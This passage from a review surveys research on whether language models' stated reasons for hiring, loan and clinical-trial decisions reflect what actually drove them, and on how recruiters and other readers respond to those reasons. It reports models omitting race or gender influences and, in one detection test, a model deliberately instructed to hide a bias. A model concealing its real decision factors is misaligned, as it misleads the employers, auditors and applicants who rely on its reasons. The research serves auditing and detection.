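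For each résumé and each of four names, the model wrote 500 chains of thought. The researchers cut each chain at every sentence and had the model continue once from each cut. If 46% of continuations starting just before a sentence lead to an interview, and 51% of those starting just after it do, the sentence raised the chance of an interview by 5 percentage points. One continuation per cut is too few to measure the effect of a single sentence, so they averaged over groups of similar sentences.

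Some ordinary remarks affected the chance of a yes. A remark that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised it by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, a remark that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points.

The name on the résumé affected which remarks the model made. Sentences that favored an interview tended to appear more often for Black women than for white men, although the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of race and gender on the decision. That estimate was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. It is less reliable than the resampling results because a sentence that only states the decision could count as part of the explanation.

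Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the model does reason its way to a decision, but the applicant's name makes it more likely to mention some true observations than others. Todd Baker's and Tamika Williams's résumés both lacked modern cloud technology. A reviewer who checks the reasoning sentence by sentence will find nothing false in it. Detecting the name's influence requires comparing many chains of thought for different names, and resampling them takes too much compute to do for every applicant.

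### Edits that change two things and judges that misread

Every result so far depends on the edit changing only one thing, but edits made by language models sometimes change more. In one loan example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the edit was supposed to change only the tone, from casual to formal. It also changed the applicant's reason for wanting a vacation, from relaxing and having a good time to letting the family recharge. The model approved the formal version, but the mention of a family may have helped as much as the tone.

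Fluent Spanish is a skill as well as a possible sign of ethnicity, so the researchers also tested other languages on 200 résumés with each of four models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2.0 points. Mandarin raised one model's rate by 5.5 points and had smaller effects or none on the others. These results are consistent with the models responding to an ethnic association rather than to languages in general, but the samples are too small to confirm this.

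The automatic check on the edits removed 42% of the candidate factors, and some faulty edits probably got through. Edits that change only a single name or word are much less likely to be faulty. The results for race and gender rest mostly on such edits, so this problem weakens them less than it weakens the results for tone or language.

Deciding whether a reason cites a factor is another source of error. "The applicant works as a nurse" may be a ground for a loan decision or just a summary of the application. GPT-5-mini, which Arcuschin and colleagues used as the judge, agreed with two human readers on 84 of 100 texts. It tended to err by counting citations that the readers didn't, so the software would miss real omissions more often than it reported false ones.

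The researchers also tested the software on planted biases. They instructed a model to favor certain loan applicants, and to hide the bias in 40 cases and be open about it in another 40. The software caught 34 of the hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the open ones. The exact citation threshold matters little, because only 8% of factors had citation rates between 20% and 40%.

### Small effects and older models

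An average effect of 3.4 points changes the outcome for about 34 in every 1,000 applicants. The effects may be smaller still, since about a third of the 52 have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. But these intervals overstate the uncertainty, because the researchers used a formula meant for two separate groups, and comparing two versions of the same application is more precise.

Selection is a bigger problem. Effects that pass strict tests are more likely to be overestimates, especially when testing stops as soon as the result looks strong. Arcuschin and colleagues call their effects lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline results, but that reduces the number of findings, not the size of each effect.

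In one of their own checks, they took four factors that the search had reported for other models, wrote new edits three times and tested them on all 1,336 résumés with Gemma 3 12B. The effects for race and gender ranged from 0.2 to 2.3 points, apart from one gender measure at 2.4, and the effect for Spanish reached 2.6. Five factors that had not been significant, such as willingness to relocate, had effects between 0.9 and 3.1. The direction was always the same, so the influences are probably real, but a list of "significant" factors can leave out others that matter just as much.

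Most of the tested models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may treat names more evenly, as Vohra and Ravikiran's audit suggests, but that audit can't show whether they respond to factors it didn't vary, such as writing style. Training a model to reason doesn't seem to make it mention more of the factors behind its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built on the same base, and found that three unmentioned factors influenced each model's loan decisions.

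### What a two-sentence reason can leave out

A two-sentence reason can't list every factor behind a decision. If a formal tone gave an applicant a slight advantage, a recruiter can reasonably leave it out and mention the five years of experience that mattered more. Karvonen and Marks asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning in their standard prompt, so some omissions there are unsurprising. But Claude Sonnet 4's texts about Tamika Williams and Todd Baker gave long lists of strengths and concerns and left out the only thing that differed between the candidates.

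Whether an omission matters depends on which factor was left out as well as how much it changed the score. A hiring manager who learned that a candidate's name had added 3 points would want to correct the ranker, but not if the points had come from relevant training. Failing to mention a protected characteristic is therefore serious even when its effect is small.

Adding the characteristic to every applicant's reason would also be inaccurate. In the religion test, about 86% of the loan applicants got the same decision under both versions. For most of them, a reason that leaves out religion may be correct, and a sentence saying that religion affected the decision would be false. The test can't identify the exceptions, so an employer can report the effect only for the group, by recording which factors it varied and how many decisions changed.

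## Whether the reasons that are stated carry weight

A model's stated reasons may be true even if they leave out race. If the stated reason for rejecting a patient is poor kidney function, someone can check whether kidney function affected the decision. Researchers have checked stated reasons by changing the factor a reason names and rerunning the model, by testing whether a reason helps others predict the model's next decision, and by asking the model how much weight it gives each factor.

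### Removing the stated obstacle

A trial matcher that rejects a patient usually names the criteria the patient fails. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, a language model edits the patient's record as little as possible to remove those obstacles. A second model checks that the new record makes medical sense, removes the stated obstacles and adds no new ones. The same matcher then judges the patient again. The pivotal flip rate is the share of decisions that reverse:

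pivotal flip rate = reversed decisions / valid edited records

If a matcher rejects a patient because their filtration rate is 52 and the trial requires 60, the edit raises the rate to at least 60. These are the results for matchers in which a language model makes the decision:

| Matcher | Underlying model | Valid edited records | Reversed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSPM | GPT-4.1 | 417 | 111 | 26.6% |
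| LLMMatch | GPT-4.1 | 464 | 227 | 48.9% |
| LLMMatch, told to list the changes needed | GPT-4.1 | 807 | 466 | 57.7% |
| Chain of thought | GPT-5 | 602 | 358 | 59.5% |
| TrialGPT | GPT-4.1 | 599 | 366 | 61.1% |
| Chain of thought | GPT-4.1 | 866 | 563 | 65.0% |

Even the best of these matchers still rejected 35% of patients after the obstacles listed in its explanations were gone. A patient who got kidney treatment because of such an explanation could be rejected again.

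A clinician reviewed 118 of the edits across all the systems and judged about 80% valid. Adjusting for the invalid ones gives flip rates of 24.1% to 72.7%, so the overall finding stays the same. The rates also depend on which model makes and checks the edits. With GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5, the rates fell by 7 to 13 percentage points for the matchers tested both ways.

VERDICT reversed 84.3% of its decisions when the researchers edited the written record and reran the whole system. But the clinician who reviewed 15 VERDICT edits accepted only 7, and the adjusted rate of 80.9% could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 95%.

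If a decision does not reverse, the stated obstacle may have had no influence, or it may have been one of several obstacles and the matcher named only some of them. The flip rate counts both cases as failures. Both mislead a patient about what would change the outcome, but in the second case the stated reason is true but incomplete.

ZSPM's low rate may partly reflect how the researchers chose its edits. They removed only the smallest set of obstacles that the record supported and left out criteria that the record did not cover. ZSPM may have kept rejecting some patients because the edits did not supply the missing information.

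A reversal doesn't prove that the reason was proper, either. LLMMatch rejected a ten-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnea because of his age, although the trial's written criteria did not mention age. If changing his age to an adult's reversed the decision, the reason would be faithful to the matcher but have no basis in the trial's criteria.

The researchers tested only rejections, so the results don't show whether patients accepted for a stated reason would be rejected without it. They also didn't compare their edits with irrelevant ones, which might have reversed some decisions too.

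### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi (2026) included such irrelevant edits in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The candidates were films and people, each with a short profile, not job applicants. Six small open models each chose an answer to a question, then named a rejected candidate and what its profile lacked.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving the year of the director's death as 2010 and asked the question again. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. The sentence came from another film's profile and was false, but that doesn't matter for the test, because the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing.

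The first control adds an unrelated sentence of about the same length to the same profile. In the example, the model kept its original choice. The second control adds the same two sentences, one at a time, to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. If the missing fact makes the model more likely to choose any profile that contains it, it should help that candidate too.

For each comparison, this table counts the cases in which only one of the two edits moved the choice to the edited candidate. The p-values include a correction for 12 tests:

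| Edits compared | Run | Only the first moved the choice | Only the second did | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or unrelated sentence, for the candidate ruled out | Three models, four options | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Missing fact or unrelated sentence, for a candidate not mentioned | Same | 17 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| Missing fact or unrelated sentence, for the candidate ruled out | Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
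| Unrelated sentence, for the candidate ruled out or one not mentioned | First three models, six options | 36 | 9 | 4.00 | 0.0008 |

The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second, 25 / 7 = 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.54 to 8.26. This is the best evidence in the study that the content of a stated reason mattered, and the result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But the effect is small. The missing fact had a net advantage of 18 cases out of about 380, or less than 5 percentage points.

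The effect could be small even if the models' reasons were true. Rastogi excluded cases in which the model had ruled out the correct answer, and the original choice was correct in about 73% of the remaining cases in this run. A model could be right about what a profile lacked and still have no good reason to switch.

The study's main planned comparison, in the second row, was not statistically significant. It was significant with six options, but only because of one model, Mistral 7B. The result in the first row did not reappear in the second set of models, although that run may have been too small to detect it.

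The study's clearest result is that an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when it was added to the profile of the candidate the model had ruled out. That candidate is usually the model's second choice, so even a meaningless edit may be enough to change the decision. An employer who added "SQL" to a rejected applicant's CV and saw the decision change would therefore need to try an irrelevant line as well before concluding that SQL mattered.

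Fluency might explain even the supported result, because the sentences with the missing fact tended to read more naturally than the unrelated ones. In the third of cases where the two kinds of sentence were most alike in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant.

In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact that the model marked as missing. A recruiter who reads "no evidence of SQL" can check the claim by looking for SQL in the CV, which is much simpler than rerunning the model.

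An early version of Rastogi's own software made a similar reading error. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, it recorded as the model's choice the option the model had just rejected. Leaving that error in would have made six of the 12 comparisons statistically significant instead of four.

### Predicting the next decision from the reason

If a recruiter is told that an applicant was not shortlisted for lack of experience, they should be able to predict what the model would do with a similar applicant who has more. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much explanations help with such predictions.

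Eighteen models answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets and explained each answer. One dataset covers whether an employee is likely to leave a company soon, and others cover heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. A second model, the predictor, then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases also came from the datasets, which avoids the impossible candidates that artificial edits can create. Outside the moral dilemmas, they differed from the original in at most two features.

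The researchers repeated this for 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results of five predictors. Their score, the normalized simulatability gain, is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 0.0955 / 0.2750 = 0.347, so the explanations removed about 35% of the predictors' errors. A gain of 1 would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean they made predictions worse.

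All 18 models had positive gains, ranging from 11% to 37%, which is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide. But predictors given the explanations were still wrong 18% to 30% of the time, partly because the models answer inconsistently. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for a predictor given the model's explanations.

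Gains also varied widely between tasks, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations.

The explanations helped the better predictors less. They raised accuracy by 11 or 12 points for the three weaker predictors and by about 5 points for the two stronger ones, eliminating just under a quarter of the stronger predictors' errors. Part of the benefit came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too often that a small change in the case would change the answer. In cases where the answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b made this mistake 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% of the time with them.

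### How much comes from the model's own knowledge

Any sensible argument for an answer might help a predictor, whether or not it describes the model's reasoning. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. These are the average gains for the three strongest models in each family:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
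|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage is small. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was an argument any capable model could have made.

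In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's mentioned low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. The two models gave different answers about a similar employee who was better educated and had worked there longer. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer for this second employee when they read that model's own explanation, and all five were wrong when they read the other model's.

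Between 5% and 15% of explanations counted as "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. The label is a little too strong for some cases, because the predictors may already have been wrong before they read the explanation.

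### The form of the explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a similar test to compare types of explanation. Three small open models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The gains here are in percentage points of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
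| Chain of thought written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Template quoting the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Template naming the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The plain template that quoted a sentence was much more useful than a fluent version of the attribution. An employer who polishes computed reasons with a language model may therefore make them more pleasant to read but less informative.

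The large gain from chains of thought comes only partly from what they reveal about a particular model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2, so it probably helped largely by working through the passage. The ranking of formats may also differ on other tasks. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, the Qwen 3 models' explanations for users were more helpful than their chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

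Both studies used language models as the predictors, so people might benefit more or less from the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also describes a version of the test with human participants, and notes that an explanation can mislead its reader.

### Decisions with surprising causes

Explanations may help less when a model behaves in ways common sense would not predict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for such behavior in real chatbot conversations. Their software, CHIVE, finds an unexpected response, suggests possible causes, and tests each by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses.

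In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that produces random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

For behavior like this, three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help other models predict which edits would matter. When the researchers ran CHIVE on reasoning models, they also found many responses whose causes were hard to predict even with the chain of thought in view. These findings are compatible with the positive results of Mayne and colleagues because the two studies chose their cases differently. CHIVE was used to look specifically for unexpected behavior. A generic argument is often good enough to predict who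 a model thinks will leave a job, but it is little use when the real cause is the name of a parameter.

The stated reasons will explain only some of the decisions in a shortlist. "Five years of relevant experience" may predict how a ranker treats most applicants, but the ranker may also be affected by a heading or a file format that no explanation would mention.

### Asking a model for its weights

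An employer who ranks candidates with a weighted sum can look up how much experience counts, and one who uses a language model can ask the model instead. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers are accurate by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light for a condo, and they drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The decision-maker always picked the option with the higher weighted sum.

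The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They had the models make new choices and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimates closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to state their weights.

| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
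|---|---|---|
| Original models, guessing the random weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same models after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' guesses were almost useless, so common sense can't explain the trained models' accuracy. The trained models also could not have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because they never saw the choices and the question together.

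A correlation of about 0.5 still leaves room for serious mistakes. In this invented example, it is 0.55:

| Attribute of a condo | Actual weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Natural light | 80 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | 40 | −30 |
| Floor area | 0 | 50 |
| Quiet surroundings | −40 | 20 |
| Walkable neighborhood | −80 | −50 |

The stated weights are correct about which attributes count most for and against a condo. But the direction is wrong for ceiling height and quiet, and floor area has a large stated weight even though it has no effect. If the stated criteria of an employer's model had similar errors, advice based on them would lower some applicants' scores.

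### Training models to report on themselves

The correlations rose to about 0.75 after Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the true weights for half of the decision-makers. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves. For comparison, they say the best correlation they know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The improvement also carried over to preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new decision-makers, where the models relied on their own assumptions about what each would want, training raised the correlation between stated and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense may explain some of this accuracy, since the same assumptions could shape both the models' choices and their reports.

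All of these tests involved choices between two options with five listed attributes, and Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models look inward at all. A model that learns a preference may also learn to describe it without looking inward. For an employer, the accuracy of a report matters more than how the model produces it, but a report that doesn't come from looking inward may be less reliable in unfamiliar situations.

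Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of behavior. They showed a model one of its own responses and a possible edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change what it did. They determined the correct answers by running the edited prompts. The trained models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on a standard test with planted hints. This is encouraging because earlier training of this kind generalized only narrowly. One method they cite gained 35 points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

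Training models to write better explanations gave weaker and more mixed results. Models seem to learn to answer "would this change your decision?" more easily than they learn to state the cause unprompted, but someone has to suspect the cause already to ask that question. An employer with access to the ranker could also get a more reliable answer by making the change and rerunning the ranker.

### How a reason can be informative and incomplete

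These results are compatible with the evidence that models' stated reasons leave out race, gender and other factors that influence their decisions. Suppose the employer's ranker adds 0.035 to C's score because of C's name. C's score rises from 0.69 to 0.725, just above B's 0.72, and C gets the second interview. The stated reasons include only skills, experience and availability, with the correct weights. Someone who used those reasons to predict the order of the four candidates would get five of the six pairs right, but would get B and C wrong, the pair that decides who gets the second interview.

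The same thing can happen in a large test. Arcuschin and colleagues found unmentioned factors that changed acceptance rates by an average of 3.4 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, predictors were still wrong about 18% of the time after reading the explanations, so an influence of that size could easily go undetected. A model could have one of the largest gains in the study and still treat some applicants differently because of their names.

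On the income data, Mayne and colleagues found that highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed between the two cases, but not when sex, race or age did. They conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts and were not hiding social bias. That is a reasonable reading of the average, but averaging could obscure a small influence of sex, race or age on close decisions.

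Omitted reasons may also explain some of the low flip rates in trial matching. If an explanation names only one of two obstacles, a recruiter could still use it to understand the general pattern of decisions, but should not promise an applicant that fixing that obstacle will be enough.

An auditor who asks a model for weights supplies the list of factors, so the auditor could include one the model might omit, such as the applicant's name. But Plunkett and colleagues tested preferences about things such as condos, which a model has no obvious reason to conceal. Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown whether explanations that are informative in harmless settings remain so when a model has an incentive to misreport. If a model answers that names carry no weight, the auditor still has to swap the names and count how many decisions change.

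## What readers do with the reasons

A recruiter with a shortlist of five usually just reads the reasons and decides whom to call. Researchers have measured whether such readers like an explanation, trust the system, decide accurately and reject bad recommendations. An explanation can improve some of these outcomes and leave others unchanged or worse.

Suppose a system recommends an interview or a rejection for each of 100 applicants, and 80 of its recommendations are right. In this invented example, a recruiter makes the final decisions with and without written reasons:

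| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations followed, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Bad recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| All recommendations followed | 78 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

When the shortlist includes reasons, the recruiter agrees with the system more often and might well report trusting it more. The number of correct decisions stays the same, because the recruiter follows six more good recommendations and six more bad ones. But the recruiter catches only half as many of the system's mistakes, so an employer who counts on the recruiter to catch them is worse off.

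### Highlights that helped and highlights that hurt

Recruiters often choose among a few documents that software has already picked out. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 271 people online a simple version of this task. For each question, participants had three minutes to find which of three articles a short news summary described. Each article came with a language model's score for its similarity to the summary.

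In 12 of the 16 questions, all three articles covered the same topic and differed only in small details. On these hard questions, the highest-scoring article was the right one a third of the time, no better than a random pick.

One group saw only the scores, and four other groups also saw text highlighted, each by a different method. SHAP highlighted the words that had raised or lowered an article's score. BERTSum, a summarizing program, highlighted three key sentences. The other two methods, which the researchers designed for this task, highlighted the sentences in each article that were most similar to each sentence of the summary. One measured similarity by shared words and the other by meaning.

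| Highlights | Correct answers on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| SHAP | 35.2% |
| BERTSum | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning | 58.6% |

Matching by shared words also beat having no highlights. People who saw the sentences closest in meaning took 33 seconds per hard question, compared with 42 seconds for those without highlights. The SHAP group was also faster than the group without highlights, but more often wrong.

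SHAP explains why the model gave an article its score, which is little help when the score is misleading. For one summary about a volcano in Chile, the detail that identified the right article was that volcanic flows had raised the rivers. Both task-specific methods visibly highlighted that detail, but SHAP and BERTSum did not. The equivalent of these better methods for a shortlist would show each job requirement beside the closest passage in the CV.

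The task favors methods that compare texts sentence by sentence. When a summary fitted several articles, the researchers added a detail found only in the right one, which such methods are good at finding. An applicant's suitability rarely depends on one sentence. On the four easy questions, no type of highlight made a clear difference.

Most people in every highlight group said the highlights were helpful, even in the groups whose accuracy had fallen. An employer who surveyed recruiters about SHAP highlights could get favorable answers about a feature that was making the recruiters' choices worse.

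### What people in hiring asked for

In *Creating Healthy Friction*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024) followed up their earlier interviews by studying a larger group of ten job seekers, ten recruiters and ten company representatives. Each participant looked for the best match among five recommended vacancies or candidates. Each recommendation came with an explanation in the form of text, a bar chart and a graph.

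Participants did this twice with the same list, once with explanations that used the matching model's own weights and once with explanations that used random weights instead. The random explanations still cited real facts about the candidate and the vacancy, so they were grounded but not faithful.

| Average result | Real weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the choice (0 to 3) | 1.03 | 1.33 |
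| Seconds to decide | 330 | 366 |
| Transparency (1 to 10) | 7.43 | 7.12 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 7.02 | 6.65 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 6.65 | 6.36 |

None of these differences was statistically significant in any of the three groups. The experiment had little chance of detecting an effect on accuracy, because only seven of the 30 participants changed their choice between rounds.

The interviews help explain why random weights made so little difference. Many participants chose using their own knowledge and then assumed the model's reason was the same as theirs. For example, they described similar work experience as the model's main argument even when the random explanation gave it less weight than average. The two versions of the text often differed only in phrases such as "somewhat important" and "very important", and many readers didn't notice the difference.

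Job seekers and recruiters preferred the text explanations. Company representatives were divided about the graph, although most expected to use it more with practice. All three groups wanted explanations to repeat exact phrases from the CV or vacancy. Everyone could open all three formats, so the study can't show whether people made better decisions with the format they preferred.

*Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) tested understanding more directly with 410 human resources managers in Germany. The researchers recreated a commercial dashboard that ranked one candidate first, above candidates with much higher skill matches, without giving a reason. Managers rated this dashboard and then a version that added either the important features, a "what if" explanation or the ranking criteria.

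All three additions raised the managers' ratings for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, but they mostly didn't help the managers answer five factual questions about what the dashboard showed. Among managers who rated their knowledge of AI as low, the "what if" explanation reduced the average from 2.93 correct answers to 2.36. Those who rated their knowledge as high improved from 1.98 to 3.35 when they saw the important features, but that group had started unusually low. Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so practice may account for part of any improvement.

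### Choosing from biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased system. They recruited 528 people in the United States to read job descriptions and résumés for 16 occupations. Each scenario had two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and a fifth candidate who lacked the qualifications. Other people had already rated the four qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so they nearly always had to favor one racial group.

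Each participant completed one scenario without recommendations, one with balanced recommendations and two with biased ones. The researchers simulated the recommendations. They based the moderate bias toward white candidates in high-status jobs on the behavior of three real language models. These are the results for high-status jobs, from 1,526 usable scenarios across all jobs:

| Recommendations | Recommendations favoring white candidates | Participants favoring white candidates |
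|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no AI recommendations. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington that unless bias was obvious, "people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

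The severe results are weaker evidence that people notice obvious bias. When every recommendation favors white candidates, any independent choice can only lower their share, so participants could have ended up at 90% without suspecting anything. They also had no good way to detect a pattern, because each person saw only two biased scenarios, and the qualified candidates were so close that the recommendation was a reasonable tie-breaker in either one. An employer would have to look for such a bias across many shortlists.

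Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing. This test, often part of bias training, times how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures for high and low status. Taking it first increased the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes by about 13%. But this result combines scenarios with and without biased recommendations, so it doesn't show that the test made people follow the system less. The individual comparisons also weren't statistically significant. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias in them.

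### Adding a written rationale

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) varied whether people saw a model's reasoning. The 752 participants played hiring managers and earned money for correct decisions. They saw each candidate's ratings for education and experience, made a decision, then saw the recommendation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. From the 21st candidate on, they also saw a rating for personality fit, the most important factor in the formula for the correct answer. The researchers told them the model did not have this rating.

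| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the model, same information | Agreement when people knew more | Gain in accuracy from knowing more (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

Once participants knew more than the model, they were right to disagree with it more often, but those who saw its reasoning did so less. Similarly, a fluent reason based on the CV may lead a recruiter who has met an applicant to give the meeting too little weight. The drop in the accuracy gain may exaggerate this effect. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, which left those participants less room to improve in the second.

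Rationales had a similar effect when real evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, gave 228 evaluators either no AI help, AI recommendations alone, or AI recommendations with rationales. Evaluators screened better with either kind of AI help than with none. Adding rationales made them follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. Evaluators were especially likely to side with the AI when it recommended rejection, and there were signs that the rationales led them to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas.

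*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that explanations increased compliance without improving accuracy. The 320 participants predicted people's incomes or whether students would pass a course, with GPT-4o's predictions as an aid. Adding neutral explanations made participants follow those predictions significantly more often, but accuracy didn't change noticeably because they also followed more of the wrong ones.

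### When the recommendation is right and when it is wrong

Explanations can still help on average if the system is usually right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students choose medications in 15 cases each, with advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right about 73% of the time. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The net effect is

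0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would do more harm than good only when the system was right less than 44% of the time. Showing explanations could therefore improve a hospital's average results while making its doctors worse at catching the system's errors. Missing those errors matters more if the system is the main source of errors, or if its errors mostly affect one group of patients.

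Explanations helped people catch errors in at least one kind of task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on logic questions from the American law school admission test, using a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's predictions got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right. The people who saw explanations agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were the highest of any condition.

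The difference is plausibly due to how much effort checking takes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues on why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. In many experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. A logic question contains everything needed to test the argument, and the better highlights in the document-matching experiment took readers straight to the relevant sentence. A recruiter can't check "likely to adapt well" as easily.

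Reasons can also draw attention to something the reader missed. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes researchers selecting papers for literature reviews. In one case, two reviewers overlooked a relevant paper on time pressure in software teams that two language models correctly included. In such cases, reading the model's rationale led the reviewers to revise their decision. These individual cases don't show how often a rationale misleads someone instead.

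In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in recruitment, candidates passed the final human interview more often when the recruiters who shortlisted them had received a report on an AI-led interview. The candidates were the same in both conditions, and only the information shown to recruiters differed. But the report included information that wasn't in the CV, so the result doesn't show that recruiters would benefit from a paragraph explaining a score.

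In a lending experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that people were more likely to override a model when its explanation showed that it penalized women or non-white borrowers. The reasons that language models give usually leave out such influences, so a recruiter would rarely get that warning. Some people also prefer not to know about bias. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the model's predictions but avoided its explanations.

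### Why people follow bad advice

People follow wrong suggestions even without a written reason. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

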